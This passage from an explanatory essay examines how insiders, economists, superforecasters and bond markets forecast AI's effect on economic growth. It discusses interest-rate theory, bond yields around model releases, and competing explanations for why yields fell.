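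People at AI companies use models months before the public does and see how much faster their own work is going, which gives them information that economists lack. That is good evidence about AI's abilities, but not about how fast a hospital or a building firm will change, which is what most of the disagreement is about. They also have something to gain from dramatic forecasts, because their employers need to raise enormous sums and their shares are worth more if investors believe in fast growth. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund based on his view of AI. In addition, people who expected little from AI were less likely to join these companies.

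Economists know more about how earlier technologies spread, though all of those technologies needed people to run them. Economists also gain little from a bold forecast. If an economist predicts 2.5% growth and it turns out to be 20%, almost every colleague will have made the same mistake, but one who wrongly predicts 20% will look foolish alone. The survey did little to offset this, because it paid experts for their time and gave prizes for the best explanations, not for accuracy, which nobody could have judged for 2050.

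### A superforecaster who disagreed

Peter McCluskey, who expects weak links to give way quickly, was one of the superforecasters. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he writes that he expected to differ from the others but was shocked by how much. He kept no record of his original answers, so he reports the ones he gave to nearly identical questions in the February survey. His median forecast was growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th of 85%. At 32%, the US economy would become about 260 times as large in those twenty years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%. Even at his 10th percentile, it would become eight times as large.

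He gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster. But he thinks which scenario occurs matters much less than what happens after 2030. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, though perhaps a couple of years later in the moderate case. He suspects that many others imagined AI improving until 2030 and then stopping, which would let them avoid making strange forecasts for 2050.

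He also doubts that anyone can separate AI's abilities from how fast businesses adopt it. Economists expect adoption to take decades because existing firms change slowly, but an AI that could found and run companies would not depend on those firms.

One economist takes the opposite view, in which growth is high while industries adopt AI and falls once they all have, so AI raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. McCluskey replies that human-level AI works like rapid population growth, so growth has no reason to return to normal when adoption ends. Who is right depends on whether any essential tasks still need people. Another economist put 20% growth in the upper tail to represent "material utopia for all", adding that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. In McCluskey's view, this economist accepts that McCluskey's scenario is possible but won't attach a useful number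 to it.

McCluskey thinks many of the survey's forecasts will turn out too low by a factor of about ten. He is still puzzled by the disagreement, but he is fairly confident that the others didn't see anything important that he missed, so he hasn't moved his own forecasts towards the median.

### How much a survey can settle

The survey is good evidence of what these groups believed in early 2026 and how widely their beliefs varied. It shows that the typical economist expected nothing close to explosive growth, even if AI becomes extremely capable. Only two of the 69 economists came from the institute's list of well-known ones, so the sample is less distinguished than its phrase "leading economists" suggests. The respondents were also younger and more European than the invited economists as a group. Karger and colleagues adjusted for these differences, which changed the results little.

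Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that were resolved quickly, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting the economy of 2050. Averaging many opinions cancels out individual errors but not a mistake that everyone shares, such as expecting growth to stay near 3% because it has for a century, when the conditions behind it are about to change.

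The institute plans to compare the groups' forecasts with what happens. Growth up to 2030 won't show which group forecast best, because all four gave nearly the same median. It also won't refute McCluskey, whose median date for AI's effects on the whole economy becoming obvious is early 2030. Forecasts for specific scenarios are a better test. If AI matches the rapid scenario by 2030 and growth is still about 2.5%, people who expected fast adoption were wrong.

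### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that this makes long-term interest rates a forecast of AI's effects. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract their money. The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

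where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures impatience, σ is how much people want to keep their spending even over time, and *g* is the growth rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk that AI kills everyone also raises rates, because there is no point in saving for a future nobody will see. Both hopes and fears about AI should therefore push rates up.

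The formula roughly fits the past. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the data cover only a few decades. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which by this pattern implies expected growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly mistaken, in which case someone could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

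Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March, Halperin, who co-wrote the survey paper, put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He attributes most of the increase to central banks fighting inflation and thinks borrowing by AI companies has probably contributed. He sees no sign that investors share the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco. He considers rates a "gut check" on whether investors expect growth of 10% or 30%, and says an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, thinks that if even a modest boom like that of the 1990s is coming, rates are too low.

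### Bond yields around new AI models

Another approach is to watch how bonds react to news. Bond yields, the annual return a buyer gets at today's price, should rise when investors expect faster growth. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

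To test whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. They also sorted the releases by whether the median date that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predicted for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier. Around the other 13, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

This is the opposite of what the formula predicts. Taken literally, the fall means that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, by about 1.5 percentage points a year over all 30 releases. The alternative is that they became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of unlimited abundance. For that to explain the whole fall, the annual chance they assign to such an extreme event would have to drop by 2.9 points, so it must have started at 2.9% or more. By the same theory, a 2.9%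 chance alone would have added 2.9 points to real rates, yet the 30-year real rate averaged only 0.7% in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi don't take either reading at face value.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found the same fall in yields around these releases, but a rise of roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. When both kinds are included, the total effect is hard to tell from zero. Investors may expect open models to affect the economy differently. The 30 dates in three years, many only weeks apart, may also be too few to support any conclusion about direction.

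### Why low rates might not mean slow growth

If the fall in yields is real, it needs another explanation, and any such explanation weakens the argument that low rates mean investors expect slow growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, proposes one based on inequality. In his model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains go to shareholders, and the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more.

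Chow and colleagues considered inequality but thought it would matter less, because bond prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy. They also thought that 30% growth would probably benefit nearly everyone. This second point is doubtful if machines do all the work, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model collapse while output grows 18% a year.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron think the explanation is that AI could make US government debt safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, they point out that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, which makes the government better able to repay. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more, which lowers its yield. But if investors thought the debt had become safer, the price of insurance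 against a US default should have fallen around the AI releases in Andrews and Farboodi's data, and it barely moved.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the original argument because economic growth can come as new products as well as more of the old ones. If investors expect AI to produce treatments for ageing that nobody can buy today, they may want to save more to afford them.

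Share prices are also hard to interpret. Shares in AI companies may be expensive because investors expect those companies to make large profits, even if they don't expect the whole economy to speed up. Higher interest rates would also reduce the value of all shares. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the S&P 500 index nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much around the releases.

Even if the original theory is right, real interest rates can reveal only a strong belief in explosive growth. Suppose investors think there is a probability *p* that, within 30 years, AI will either kill everyone or make them so rich that a bond's payment is worth nothing to them. The bond then loses a fraction *p* of its value, which adds −ln(1 − *p*)/30 to its annual yield. A 90% chance would add 7.7 percentage points, which real rates clearly rule out. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points, which would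 be hard to reconcile with a total of 2.75%. A 10% chance would add only 0.35 points, less than a quarter of the rise in the 30-year real rate between March and December 2022.
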